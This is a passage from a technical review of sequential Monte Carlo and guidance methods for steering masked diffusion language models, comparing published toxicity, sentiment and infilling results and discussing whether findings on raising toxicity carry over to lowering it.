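| Trained proposal alone | 1 | 63.7% | 75.7% | 131.9 | 53% |
| Best-of-N | 8 | 6.3% | 16.7% | 127.4 | 56% |
| SMC, base model | 8 | 26.7% | 40.0% | 132.3 | 57% |
| SMC, gradient proposal | 8 | 95.0% | 86.3% | 132.1 | 57% |
| SMC, trained proposal | 8 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 147.6 | 44% |

Best-of-N produces a toxic text about as often as expected by chance, since eight independent texts, each with a 0.8% chance of being toxic, include at least one toxic text 6.2% of the time. A single draw from the trained proposal is toxic more often than the output of SMC with the base model and 16 particles, which is toxic 52.3% of the time.

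The benefit of the weights is clearest with the gradient proposal. On its own, it produces much less fluent text, with a perplexity of 216.7. Perplexity falls to 199.9 with two particles, 137.8 with four and 132.1 with eight, because the weight penalizes wording to which the base model assigns low probability. Toxicity rises at the same time, so control improves here without a loss of fluency.

The trained proposal reduces variety. The share of distinct words falls from 56% to 44% with eight particles and to 40% with 16. One possible reason is that Ou and colleagues multiplied the reward by 20 in training but by only 5 when sampling, so they trained the proposal toward a narrower distribution than the sampler's target.

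For the trained proposal with eight particles, the paper's main results list a perplexity of 147.6 and a held-out rate of 99.7%, but its extended results list 127.0 and 100.0%. The table above uses the main results because the extended values for perplexity and variety are identical to those for four particles, which suggests a copying mistake.

The comparison also includes SVDD, a greedier method that keeps only the best of several candidates at each step. With eight candidates, it reached 92.2% on the steering classifier and 82.2% on the held-out one, far above SMC with the base model. With 16 candidates, it reached 91.0% on the held-out classifier, compared with 88.0% for the gradient proposal. Singhal and colleagues describe SVDD as aiming at the limit of infinite strength, so its high toxicity does not show that it samples a moderate target well.

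Effective sample size is closer to what a proposal should improve. Ou and colleagues measured it on images of handwritten digits, using 16 particles and 30 runs without resampling. The trained proposal had the highest effective sample size. The gradient proposal produced higher rewards than the base model but a lower effective sample size, so its linear approximation was moving particles in directions that the weighting then corrected for.

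The reported running times cover only image generation. With eight particles, an image took 25 seconds with best-of-N, 41 with SMC using the base model or the trained proposal, and 96 with SMC using the gradient proposal. The ratios for text could be quite different, since toxicity classifiers are often small.

### Trying several continuations per particle

Nested SMC approximates the twist-induced proposal by trial and error, without gradients or training. At each step, every particle does the following:

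1. Draw M candidate continuations from the base model.
2. Give each candidate the inner weight Ψ(candidate) / Ψ(old text).
3. Keep one candidate, drawn with probability proportional to its inner weight.
4. Multiply the particle's own weight by the average of the M inner weights.

The average in step 4 estimates S / Ψ, the weight of the twist-induced proposal. With M = 1, the method is ordinary SMC with the base model. In the two-token example with a perfect twist, the effective sample size after the first token is 74% of N for M = 1, 85% for M = 2 and 96% for M = 8.

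Yadala Chanchu and colleagues also test a fully adapted version, which computes the averages before resampling. It can then copy the most promising particles and draw a separate continuation for each copy, so the copies differ immediately.

For each setting, the researchers steered MDLM toward toxic text on 15 prompts and generated 10 texts per prompt, for a total of 150. The main comparison uses four outer particles, eight candidates per particle and four predicted clean texts for each estimate of Ψ.

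| Method | Toxicity rate |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.003 |
| Best-of-N | 0.022 |
| Plain SMC | 0.25 |
| Nested SMC | 0.39 |
| Fully adapted nested SMC | 0.40 |

With 150 texts, a rate near 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.04. This is too large to distinguish the two nested versions here, but their lead over plain SMC is probably real. The held-out classifier gives 0.19 for plain SMC, 0.31 for nested SMC and 0.39 for the fully adapted version.

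Yadala Chanchu and colleagues gave each method the same number of passes through the diffusion model but did not count classifier calls. If the sampler scores four clean texts for every candidate, the nested versions make 128 classifier calls per step and plain SMC makes 16. The nested versions draw their candidates from predictions the model has already made, which takes little compute, but making a fresh clean-text prediction for each candidate would require more passes.

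Control weakens as the scored passage gets longer. These rates are for eight particles with eight candidates each:

| Method | 50 tokens scored | 100 tokens scored | 300 tokens scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SMC | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Nested SMC | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Fully adapted nested SMC | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Toxicity is harder to predict over a long passage, so early estimates of Ψ are noisier. At 300 tokens, trying more candidates adds almost nothing unless the sampler also uses them to decide which particles to copy. The 50-token rates match those in the paper's main sweep of settings, so the 0.39 and 0.40 above are probably for short passages too.

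The number of outer particles mattered most. Increasing it from four to eight raised plain SMC from 0.25 to 0.57, higher than either nested version reached with four. Scoring 16 predicted clean texts instead of four helped less, raising plain SMC to 0.31 with four particles and 0.67 with eight. More candidates helped up to about eight or 16 per particle, but the held-out rates were lower at 32 than at 16, possibly because of overfitting to the steering classifier. Small differences in these sweeps are unreliable, because the same setting (nested SMC with eight particles and four candidates) scores 0.59 in one table and 0.70 in another.

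The paper also corrects an error in a 2025 tutorial by Masatoshi Uehara and colleagues. Their algorithm, which they also call nested SMC, weights a candidate by Ψ(candidate) without dividing by Ψ(old text), so it counts old estimates again at every step, as in the sad-story program. In the two-token example, this raises the probability of A from 0.794 to 0.937. Adding particles does not help because the sampler targets the wrong distribution.

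The repeated counting gave a lower toxicity rate than the corrected version, although one might expect it to make the text too toxic. With four particles and eight candidates, the rate was 0.17 compared with 0.39, and with eight particles it was 0.20 compared with 0.70. Early estimates are noisy, and counting them repeatedly may make the sampler commit to a few openings before it has useful information.

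### Rejection sampling for yes-or-no rules

Some constraints, such as a list of banned words, rule tokens in or out. The ideal one-step proposal is then the base model restricted to permitted tokens, and the weight is their total probability, as in Lew and colleagues' five-letter example. Computing both usually means checking the whole vocabulary at every step.

Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, avoid most of these checks. The sampler draws a token from the base model and checks it. If the rule forbids the token, the sampler removes it from the vocabulary and draws again until it finds a permitted one, which becomes the next token. To estimate the weight, it puts that token back and continues drawing until it finds a permitted token a second time. The estimate is

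weight = (1 − R) / (n + 1)

where R is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success and n is the number rejected in both rounds.

For example, suppose a single banned token has probability 0.4. Two immediate successes have probability 0.36 and give a weight of 1. A success followed by a rejection has probability 0.24 and gives a weight of 1/2. An initial rejection has probability 0.4 and gives a weight of 0.6/2 = 0.3. The average weight is 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.6, which is exactly the probability of the permitted tokens. SMC only requires the estimate to be right on average, so the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

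In a pattern-matching task, the sampler typically checked two or three tokens per step. Without the weights, it was about as accurate as checking the whole vocabulary and took 0.13 seconds per example instead of 6.91. The sampler slows down when several forbidden tokens are each about as probable as all the permitted ones together.

With the weights and five particles, the method reached an accuracy of 0.903 on generating JSON data files and took 10.5 seconds. SMC that drew from the base model with ten particles and filtered afterwards reached 0.866 in 6.3 seconds. None of the five tasks involved toxicity. The method suits banned words, because later text cannot remove them. A classifier cut-off on unfinished text is unsuitable because it could forbid "The word 'idiot' comes from" even though the sentence would end harmlessly.

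### A rule for choosing

A good first step is to use the base model as the proposal and check the effective sample size on typical prompts. If it is a large share of N, a more elaborate proposal would help little. If it is low, doubling the number of particles is worth trying first, because it requires no new code and had the largest effect in the nested experiments.

If that is too slow or still not enough, the choice depends on what is already available. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling suits a list of banned words. The twist-induced proposal suits a twist network that scores the whole vocabulary in one pass. An existing guided model is worth keeping, with the weights added. For a diffusion model with a fast classifier, nested SMC with about eight candidates per particle is a reasonable next step, preferably fully adapted when the scored passage is long. The gradient proposal is an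 alternative if the classifier has usable gradients, but with fewer than four particles it is likely to produce clumsy text. A trained proposal makes sense for a fixed constraint and a large volume of text, as long as someone checks that the output stays varied.

You can compare two proposals by running both on the same prompts without resampling and dividing each one's effective sample size by its running time. Resampling would even out the weights and hide the difference.

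## Comparing the sampler with guidance across control strengths

A guided model can write text on its own or serve as the proposal in a particle sampler. Running it both ways shows what the weights and resampling add. Lee and colleagues made the most direct comparison on text, testing each method at several strengths. They gave a talk on the work at an ICLR 2025 workshop, and their September 2025 revision kept all the table figures from the first version.

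### The weights of a guided particle

Alongside the base model, the sampler uses a conditional model, here a fine-tuned copy that also reads a description of the wanted attribute. Its probabilities are written p_cond, and classifier-free guidance at strength β supplies the proposal q. After each denoising step, the sampler multiplies a particle's weight by

[p0(new text | old text) / q(new text | old text)] · [p_cond(new text | old text) / p0(new text | old text)]^α

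and it resamples when the effective sample size falls below a threshold.

This is the usual incremental weight, because p_cond / p0 equals ψ(new text) / ψ(old text). The conditional model serves as a prefix classifier.

The two strengths have different jobs. β decides which texts the particles try, and α decides which distribution the weights aim at. Guidance multiplies p0 by (p_cond / p0)^β and divides by S, the sum of these products over all possible new texts. Substituting this for q gives

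incremental weight = S · (p_cond / p0)^(α − β)

When α = β, the only term left is S, the sum that guidance computes and then discards. When both strengths are 1, S is the sum of the conditional model's probabilities, so it equals 1. The particles then keep equal weights, so the sampler never resamples and produces the same output as ordinary guidance.

Lee and colleagues first derive the weight for continuous time, where each masked position waits a random time before it gets a word. Guidance changes how quickly positions fill in, so the weight must also correct for that. While a particle waits, it gains weight if the guided process was more likely than the base process to have filled a position by then.

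These corrections need no extra network passes, since the networks already return a probability for every word. Hasan, Ohanesian and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Feynman-Kac Correctors*, derive similar weights for several ways of combining masked diffusion models. One of their targets is p1^γ · p2^(1−γ), where p1 and p2 are two models or one model with two prompts. Lee and colleagues' target has the same form, because p0 · (p_cond / p0)^α equals p_cond^α · p0^(1−α).

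The weights become more uneven as α moves further from β. In the two-token example with guidance at β = 1 as the proposal, the effective sample size is 100% of N at α = 1, 90% at α = 2, 63% at α = 4 and 44% at α = 8. For a text with ten independent parts like this example and no resampling, 50 particles would have an effective sample size of about 17 at α = 2, and at α = 4 a single particle would hold nearly all the weight.

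Partway through a text, the weights use ψ^α instead of the optimal twist. Like any imperfect twist, ψ^α makes the sampler less efficient but doesn't change its final target. Lee and colleagues use it because learning the optimal twist would usually require simulation that takes a lot of computation.

The lack of a classifier at the last step matters more. Learned networks supply the ratio p_cond / p0 even at that step, so they define φ, and a high α magnifies their errors. The ratio may also measure more than toxicity. The description implies that p0 is the original model, which was trained on general web text, while the conditional model was trained on online comments. If so, a text can raise the ratio by sounding like an online comment.

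### Five runs of 50 particles

The base model is SEDD-medium, a masked diffusion model from 2024 with 320 million non-embedding parameters. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the conditional copy on Jigsaw's labelled comments, with the sentence "The generated text is toxic" as the condition. They count a higher score from Perspective API as better, so the experiment steers toward toxic text. The paper also includes two pages of samples captioned "non toxic samples", but gives no scores for steering away from toxic text.

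For each setting, "Steering Language Models Toward Low Toxicity with Sequential Monte Carlo" compares five 50-particle runs of the sampler with 250 guided texts. The guidance strength β took eleven values from 0 to 2, and α was 1, 2, 4 or 8. Each text took 100 denoising steps. The perplexity scores come from GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned on the same kind of comments, so a low perplexity here means a text reads like a typical comment.

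Both methods generate the same number of texts, and they use similar amounts of computation if all 50 particles count as output. But somebody who needs a single text has to generate 50 with the sampler and only one with guidance. With the same computation, they could also draw 50 guided texts and keep the one with the best score, but the experiment doesn't include this baseline.

It is also unclear whether the averages for SMC use the particles' weights. The pseudocode returns the particles without their weights, which can be unequal after the partial resampling that Lee and colleagues use. An unweighted average would then describe the final particles rather than the sampler's estimate of the target.

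### The sweep over guidance strength

Lee and colleagues plot toxicity and perplexity against β for SMC and guidance. Up to a β of about 1.4, SMC had higher toxicity scores than guidance at comparable perplexity. Beyond that point, the gap narrowed and perplexity got much worse for both methods. The plotted toxicity scores appear to lie between about 0.1 and 0.3, and the perplexity scale extends to 1,000. Lee and colleagues recommend a high α with a low or moderate β.

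A comparison at equal β favors the SMC sampler. For example, at β = 0.4 and α = 4, guidance pushes only weakly toward toxic text, while the sampler uses the same weak proposal but has a much stronger target. The sampler should therefore score higher even if guidance worked exactly as intended.

Comparing settings that reach the same toxicity score is fairer. Guidance matches SMC's score only at a high β, where its perplexity has risen sharply. SMC can reach similar scores from a lower β, where the text is still fluent. This is the best evidence in the sweep that the correction is useful. However, the sweep tests guidance only up to β = 2, so there is no guidance result at the same nominal strength as SMC with α = 4 or 8.

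SMC also loses fluency at high β, because the weights can only be used to select among the 50 particles sampled from the proposal, which may all be clumsy.

Lee and colleagues repeated the sweep with DEFT, another form of guidance, in which a smaller fine-tuned network supplies the ratio p_cond / p0 directly. SMC again scored higher over most of the range, with slightly worse perplexity. Guidance matched it at high β, but with much less fluent text. The scores ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.8 this time. Changing the guidance network therefore seems to have affected toxicity more than adding SMC did.

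### Results with 1,000 steps

For a second comparison, Lee and colleagues increased the number of denoising steps to 1,000, which takes ten times as much computation. They tested two values of β and also tried simply prompting the model for toxic text.

| Method | Toxicity, β = 1.0 | Toxicity, β = 1.2 | Perplexity, β = 1.0 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.455 | 0.505 | 67.5 | 70.5 |
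| SMC, α = 1 | 0.451 | 0.384 | 66.6 | 58.9 |
| SMC, α = 2 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 62.2 | 88.7 |
| SMC, α = 4 | 0.595 | 0.611 | 89.1 | 109.2 |
| SMC, α = 8 | 0.561 | 0.558 | 77.0 | 88.8 |

Prompting had a toxicity score of only 0.130 and a perplexity of 44.3. Both guidance and SMC therefore had a large effect but made the text considerably less fluent.

At β = 1, SMC with α = 2 gives the best result, scoring 0.122 higher than guidance at a slightly lower perplexity. Increasing α to 4 adds another 0.018 in toxicity but raises perplexity from 62 to 89.

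Guidance at β = 1 also scores well above the range in the 100-step graphs. Using ten times as many steps appears to have helped guidance about as much as the weights did. Someone with spare compute could therefore try adding steps before adding particles, at least with a model that fills in several words per step.

### How much of the gain comes from a stronger target

At α = β = 1, SMC and guidance have almost the same toxicity and perplexity. Every weight in the formula equals 1 at this setting, so the two rows come from the same procedure and the small differences are sampling noise.

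SMC's advantage appears only when α is larger. But that comparison sets SMC at α = 2 against guidance at β = 1, so part of SMC's higher score comes from its stronger target. The two-token example shows how large this part can be. Going from guidance at strength 1 to the exact target at strength 2 raises the mean φ from 0.733 to 0.818. Guidance at strength 2, with no correction, already reaches 0.785, about 60% of that improvement. At strength 4, guidance alone gives only 36% of the corresponding improvement. The correction accounts for the rest, so it should matter more at higher strengths.

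The experiment does not allow the same calculation for real text. Guidance gained 0.05 in toxicity when β went from 1 to 1.2. At that rate, it would match SMC with α = 2 (0.577) at a β of about 1.5. The 1,000-step table stops at 1.2, so it does not show how fluent guidance would be there. The 100-step sweep suggests that perplexity would be rising quickly by then, which would favor SMC.

A matched comparison would need to run guidance at β = 2, 4 and 8 with 1,000 steps. Even then, equal exponents would not guarantee equal control, because guidance at β = 4 does not sample the target at α = 4. Comparing the two methods' perplexity at the same toxicity score avoids this problem.

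### What the reported spreads measure

Each average in the tables has a ± value. Only the infilling table labels it a standard deviation, and none of the tables shows whether it measures variation across individual texts or across whole runs.

The ± values for toxicity must show the spread across individual texts, not across run averages. Guidance at β = 1 scores 0.455 ± 0.244, but since scores lie between 0 and 1, averages over runs of 50 independent texts could not have a standard deviation above about 0.07. Although individual texts vary a lot, the average over 250 independent guided texts has a standard error of only 0.244 / √250, or about 0.015.

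The sampler's particles are harder to judge because many descend from the same partly written text. The gain of 0.122 at α = 2 over guidance at β = 1 would be nearly six standard errors if all 250 particles were independent, but just over one if each run had collapsed to a single text. About 16 independent texts across the five runs would make it two standard errors. There were probably at least that many, because partial resampling leaves half of the particles alone each time, so the gain is probably real.

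The perplexity spreads look more like variation between runs, since one of them is only 1.5 around an average of 88.8 and individual comments surely vary more than that. If each ± covers five runs, SMC's perplexity at α = 2 and β = 1 is only about one standard error below that of guidance, which could easily be chance. The higher perplexity at α = 4 is about five standard errors away, so that loss of fluency is much clearer.

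### Sentiment and infilling

Lee and colleagues also steered the model toward positive or negative movie reviews and measured how often a classifier detected the intended sentiment. With 1,000 steps and β = 1, this accuracy was 0.882 for SMC (α = 2), 0.837 for guidance and 0.548 for prompting.

The guidance figures in this table are doubtful. The perplexities, 80.283 ± 6.825 at β = 1 and 78.388 ± 6.606 at β = 1.2, are identical to those of SMC at α = 8. The accuracy of guidance is also the same at both strengths, 0.837 ± 0.006. These repetitions appear in both the first version and the revision by Lee and colleagues. The most likely explanation is a copying mistake.

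The accuracy spread of 0.006 for guidance is also suspicious, because even runs of 250 texts should vary by about 0.023. The spreads for SMC are between 0.047 and 0.065, close to the 0.05 expected between runs of 50 texts. Because the guidance figures are in doubt, the sentiment table is weak evidence that SMC beats guidance, although the comparison with prompting does not depend on them.

The 100-step sweep for sentiment is similar to the one for toxicity. SMC was more accurate up to a β of about 1.2, with slightly higher perplexity. Above 1.4, SMC at α = 1 was about as accurate as the other methods and had lower perplexity than guidance. This is expected, because the correction pulls the text back toward a milder target when β is above α.

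In the infilling task, the model must fill a gap in a text while reproducing the words around it. For this task, Lee and colleagues also tested a simpler method called reconstruction, which overwrites the draft with the known words as the model generates. Accuracy is the share of known words that the finished text reproduces. All the methods below used 1,000 steps, and guidance and SMC used β = 1.

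| Method | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.991 | 63.9 |
| SMC, α = 1 | 0.992 | 65.0 |
| SMC, α = 4 | 0.998 | 73.6 |
| SMC, α = 8 | 0.998 | 80.6 |
| Reconstruction | 1.000 | 53.7 |

Reconstruction gives perfect accuracy and the most fluent text, even though it does not sample from the exact conditional distribution. Lee and colleagues conclude that the conditional model had not learned the task well enough, and that SMC can strengthen such a model but cannot fully make up for its errors. SMC and guidance performed equally well with DEFT at high β, and Lee and colleagues call guidance more practical because it takes less computation.

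A program can't control toxicity by inserting known words into the text, so this result provides little evidence about steering with a graded score. It does matter for constraints such as a required disclaimer or a fixed opening, which a program can insert directly, leaving only the rest to the sampler.

### Other comparisons on text

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grab a Coffee*, compared SMC with guidance on Dream and LLaDA, two much larger diffusion language models. They steered the models toward non-toxic text on prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts collection. In a second task, CommonGen, the models had to write a sentence that included a given set of concepts.

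SMC is the contrastive sampler of Kim and colleagues, D-CBG is the classifier guidance of Schiff and colleagues, and DG-TAG is another guidance method. The table gives the success rate in percent, with perplexity in brackets.

| Method | Non-toxic, Dream | Non-toxic, LLaDA | Concepts included, Dream | Concepts included, LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.5 (5.2) | 43.3 (5.3) | 38.6 (10.1) | 40.9 (14.4) |
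| SMC | 65.6 (5.4) | 54.3 (4.9) | 57.2 (33.8) | 41.5 (14.5) |
| D-CBG | 62.2 (5.0) | 72.4 (7.1) | 39.4 (10.4) | 30.7 (32.7) |
| DG-TAG | 87.9 (7.2) | 66.9 (5.4) | 29.7 (9.8) | 32.9 (14.7) |
| COFFEE | 77.6 (6.0) | 91.6 (7.2) | 100.0 (10.2) | 100.0 (20.3) |

SMC raised the non-toxic rate of both models by about 11 or 12 percentage points, but guidance reached a higher rate with DG-TAG on both models and with D-CBG on LLaDA. SMC kept perplexity close to that of the base model, while the guidance methods with the largest gains made the text less fluent. SMC's smaller gain may therefore be partly due to a weaker control setting.

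On CommonGen, SMC included more of the concepts than either guidance method. With Dream, though, its perplexity more than tripled, and with LLaDA it barely improved on the base model.

COFFEE is Xu and colleagues' own method. It combines the diffusion model's word predictions with a simple model of how words depend on one another, and it represents the objective as a finite-state machine. This lets it add up the scores of all possible completions without listing them, much as the look-ahead averages require. The sums are exact for this simplified model, but not for the diffusion model. COFFEE generates each text along one path, without resampling. It had the best result in every column except non-toxic text with Dream. For these tasks, a better look-ahead helped more than the particle sampler.

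Each method appears at only one setting per model, so the ranking could change at other control strengths. Xu and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves, and those methods' developers might have tuned them differently.

*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares SMC with classifier-free guidance on maths and coding problems, at roughly equal computation. Guidance usually runs the network twice per step, about as often as SMC with two particles. Dream-7B had an average score of 53.2 without steering, 53.8 with two-particle SMC, and 52.3 with guidance at a scale of 1.5. The comparison is of limited use for toxicity because it covers only one guidance scale and its SMC method rewards the model's own confidence instead of an outside score.

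Other toxicity experiments give each method equal computation but leave out single-path guidance. Kim and colleagues compared several samplers at equal running time and found that SMC with a gradient proposal did worse than the other methods because computing the gradients was slow. The same type of proposal had looked much better than plain SMC when Ou and colleagues gave both the same number of particles. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues kept the target strength at 10 in every toxicity experiment, so their results do not show how changing the target strength affects control.

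### What "reliable across strengths" can mean

A sampler is reliable in the strictest sense if its output distribution depends only on α, not on the proposal. The 1,000-step toxicity results allow a rough check because Lee and colleagues ran every α with two values of β. The two runs at each α have the same target, so their results should agree.

At α = 2, the toxicity scores are fairly close, at 0.577 and 0.547, but the perplexities are 62 and 89. At α = 1, toxicity falls from 0.451 to 0.384 when β rises to 1.2. This drop of 0.067 is more than half the gain that SMC at α = 2 has over guidance. With 50 particles, the output still depends noticeably on the proposal, so a user who changes β can't expect the same text quality from the same α.

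A higher α should at least give more control, because the average of log φ always rises with α under the exact target. Measured toxicity rises up to α = 4 but falls at α = 8, from 0.595 to 0.561 at β = 1 and from 0.611 to 0.558 at β = 1.2. These drops are small enough that they could be due to chance. They could also occur if the weights had become too uneven for 50 particles, or if the learned ratio and Perspective API scored the most extreme texts differently. The table gives no evidence that α = 8 provides more control than α = 4.

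The evidence better supports the more modest claim that SMC does at least as well as guidance without careful tuning of β. In the toxicity sweep, SMC scored higher than guidance at every β up to about 1.4, with little loss of fluency. SMC is therefore useful when the right guidance strength is unknown, but the result comes from one fairly small model and one steering direction.

The useful range of β may also differ in other settings. Zhou and Van de Cruys point out that the effect of guidance changes during generation, and that the balance between control and quality depends on the task and the input. A β that works for short comments may be too strong for long answers.

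To run this comparison on another model, researchers can increase β until guidance reaches the same toxicity score as SMC at each α, then compare perplexities. Both methods should use the same number of network passes, and the comparison should include a baseline that keeps the best of N guided texts. Researchers should also run each α with at least two values of β. If the results differ by more than the variation between repeated runs, the sampler probably needs more particles or a proposal closer to the target.

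## Whether results on raising toxicity carry over to lowering it

Most SMC experiments on toxicity make text more toxic. The models usually tested rarely write toxic text, so producing it on demand is a hard test for a sampler. Zhao and colleagues chose the task as an example of uncovering rare undesirable behavior. Making a chatbot less rude is the opposite task and usually a much easier one.

### What stays the same when the score changes

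The argument for carrying the results over is that only the score, φ, changes. The weights, the resampling rule and the twist functions work for any φ between 0 and 1, whether it favors toxic or harmless text. The guarantees therefore hold in both directions, as does the warning against recounting old estimates at every step.

Zhao and colleagues write that "a single sign change" turns a sampler of harmless text into a sampler of harmful text. The change replaces β with −β in their factor exp(β·r). This works well if r is a toxicity score between 0 and 1. If r is the logarithm of the toxicity probability, the factor becomes the toxicity raised to the power −β. At β = 1, a text with toxicity 0.001 would get ten times the weight of one with toxicity 0.01, although both are harmless. With φ = 1 − toxicity, the ratio is only 1.009. Redefining φ is therefore safer than flipping a sign in existing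 code.

### The difference in difficulty

The mathematics is symmetric, but the base model's output is not. Take the unsteered MDLM from the earlier experiments, whose texts the steering classifier flags 0.8% of the time, and impose a hard cut-off:

| | Keep only non-toxic texts | Keep only toxic texts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts that pass (Z) | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Average independent draws per accepted text | 1.01 | 125 |
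| Expected effective sample size, base model as proposal | 99.2% of N | 0.8% of N |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence of target from base model | 0.008 | 4.8 |

A sampler has almost nothing to correct in the non-toxic column. With eight particles, all eight would usually pass with equal weights, so the program would return an ordinary text from the base model.

The same holds for a soft score. The unsteered TinyStories texts that Kim, Nam and Lee measured had a mean toxicity of 0.010, so their mean φ for the task of lowering toxicity is 0.990. Rejection sampling would accept 99% of them at α = 1. At α = 10 it would accept at least 0.990^10, or 90%, because the mean of φ^10 is never below the tenth power of the mean φ. The effective sample size would also be at least 90% of N, so a sampler that resamples only when it falls below N/2 would hardly ever do so.

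Findings about efficiency therefore don't carry over to ordinary prompts. A proposal trained to raise toxicity can multiply the share of toxic texts many times over, but one trained to lower toxicity can reduce that share by at most 0.8 percentage points. Findings about learned twists don't carry over either. If one opening leads to toxic text 0.5% of the time and another 5% of the time, the optimal twists for a hard cut-off are 0.995 and 0.95, so resampling would barely favor the first opening even though the second is ten times as risky.

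On some prompts in Coroi's experiments with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 20 most probable next tokens all had toxicity scores near zero, so guidance had little to reduce and changed nothing. The version that acts only on tokens above a user's usual toxicity level was active on about 13% of prompts. The always-on version worked best with a penalty multiplier of 30,000, partly because the scores were so small. With that multiplier, if a user has a weight of 0.03 in a category, an extra 0.001 of toxicity in that category makes a token about 2.5 times less likely. At that strength, guidance is probably responding partly to noise in the classifier.

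Lowering toxicity also changes which classifier errors matter. Steering toward toxic text can produce harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags, such as the TinyStories story about a thumb stuck in a shoe. When steering toward harmless text, the problem is toxic text that the classifier misses. Ou and colleagues' held-out classifier flagged 5.2% of the unsteered texts, and even a perfect sampler that removed everything the steering classifier flags would leave at least 4.4%. A better classifier would therefore help more than a better sampler in lowering toxicity.

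### Rejection sampling and best-of-N as rivals

Whether a particle sampler is worth running depends on how often the prompt in question leads to toxic text. For independent draws, the arithmetic is short:

| Toxic share for this prompt | Average draws until one passes | Chance that eight draws all fail | Draws needed for a failure risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.01 | practically 0 | 1 |
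| 50% | 2 | 0.4% | 7 |
| 90% | 10 | 43% | 44 |
| 99.2% | 125 | 94% | 574 |

The last row is the only one in which lowering toxicity is as hard as the published task of raising it. The prompt in that row leads to toxic text more than 99% of the time.

For a hard toxicity cut-off, rejection sampling is better than best-of-N, the other simple method. It stops at the first text that passes, so it takes two draws on average when half the samples are toxic, while best-of-8 always takes eight. Best-of-N also selects for the lowest toxicity score even when it already has an acceptable text, which favors whatever the classifier happens to score low.

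The table applies to one prompt at a time. If half of the prompts always led to toxic text and the other half never did, the average rate would be 50%, but all eight draws would be toxic on half of the prompts instead of 0.4% of them. SMC would not help on prompts for which the base model has no acceptable continuation.

SMC has a clearer chance to outperform best-of-n sampling on long texts. Suppose a model responds to a provocative prompt with 1,000 tokens, split into 20 passages, and each passage independently has a 20% chance of being toxic. The whole text has a 0.8^20, or 1.2%, chance of being clean, so best-of-8 finds a clean text only 8.9% of the time. An SMC sampler with eight particles can check them after each passage and replace the toxic ones with copies of the clean ones. It generates as many tokens as best-of-8 but fails only if all eight particles turn toxic in the same passage,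 which happens in about one run in 20,000.

A simpler program does even better in this example. It writes a single text and redraws any passage that fails, using 25 passages on average, compared with the sampler's 160. This method is exact only because the passages are independent. In real text, an insulting opening makes later passages harder to keep clean, and redrawing the latest passage leaves the opening unchanged. Single-pass guidance has the same error, which importance weights correct.

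Strict thresholds and combined requirements also make acceptable texts rare. If 95% of texts pass a toxicity check, 20% include the requested facts and 20% fit a length limit, then 3.8% meet all three requirements, assuming the requirements are independent. Rejection sampling would generate about 26 complete texts for each one it keeps.

SMC can beat independent draws when the prompt is provocative, the text is long, the threshold is strict or several constraints apply at once, but only if its score can detect problems before the text is finished. For short replies to ordinary prompts, drawing again after a failure takes less compute and is easier to implement correctly.

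### RealToxicityPrompts

The standard test for lowering toxicity is RealToxicityPrompts, which Samuel Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study with GPT-2, describes it as 99,442 sentence fragments from OpenWebText, a large corpus of web pages. The model continues each fragment, often for only 20 tokens, and a classifier scores the continuation. Each prompt also has a toxicity score from Perspective API, so researchers can choose how toxic the prompts in their test are.

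Papers test on very different subsets of prompts. Liu and colleagues used 10,000 non-toxic prompts for the GPT-2 results described earlier. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) uses a "challenging" subset of 1,199 prompts, on the grounds that harder prompts better reveal differences between methods. Toxicity rates measured on different subsets cannot be compared.

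The usual measure, the chance that at least one of several continuations is toxic, also makes results harder to interpret. If all prompts were alike, a toxic rate of 2.9% per continuation would produce the 52% that Liu and colleagues found for unsteered GPT-2 with 25 continuations. Keeping the less toxic of two draws for each continuation would then reduce the 52% to about 2%, whereas DExperts reduced it to 12.8%. Real prompts vary, so two draws would do worse than this, and choosing with the same classifier that evaluates the text gives an unfair advantage. Even so, a detoxification method should have to beat this baseline with the same amount of compute.

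### SMC results in the low-toxicity direction

There are few published results on using SMC to lower toxicity. Two papers from 2026 report some, and both use SMC as a baseline for a different method. Between them, they test SMC on the diffusion models MDLM, Dream (7 billion parameters) and LLaDA (8 billion). Neither paper tests SMC on a left-to-right model or on a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

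Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, ran Feynman–Kac steering, the SMC method of Singhal and colleagues, on MDLM. They used 100 prompts from the most toxic end of RealToxicityPrompts, with Perspective scores of at least 0.8. They evaluated the results with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, whose "unsafe" label is broader than "toxic" because its 14 hazard categories include defamation and specialized advice as well as hate.

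| Method | Unsafe | Perplexity | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 49.0 | 15 minutes |
| Best-of-8 | 38% | 51.3 | 2.0 hours |
| SMC, 4 particles | 39% | 43.5 | 4.4 hours |
| SMC, 8 particles | 32% | 42.6 | 8.7 hours |
| Safety-aware denoiser | 33% | 34.6 | 18 minutes |

SMC with eight particles lowered the unsafe rate by ten percentage points and improved perplexity. With 100 prompts, that drop is about 1.5 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples. Because both runs used the same prompts, the comparison may be somewhat more reliable than that. The one-point gap between SMC and the safety-aware denoiser is too small to distinguish from chance.

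Best-of-8 did surprisingly badly, with 38% of its chosen texts unsafe. If each text had an independent 42% chance of being unsafe, all eight would be unsafe only 0.1% of the time. Either some prompts nearly always lead to text that Llama Guard flags, or the score used for choosing agreed poorly with Llama Guard. Either problem would also limit SMC, so the results may depend more on the prompts and the scoring than on the sampler.

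SMC also took more than four times as long as best-of-8. The base model could have generated about 35 texts per prompt in the same 8.7 hours, so the fair comparison would be with the best of those 35.

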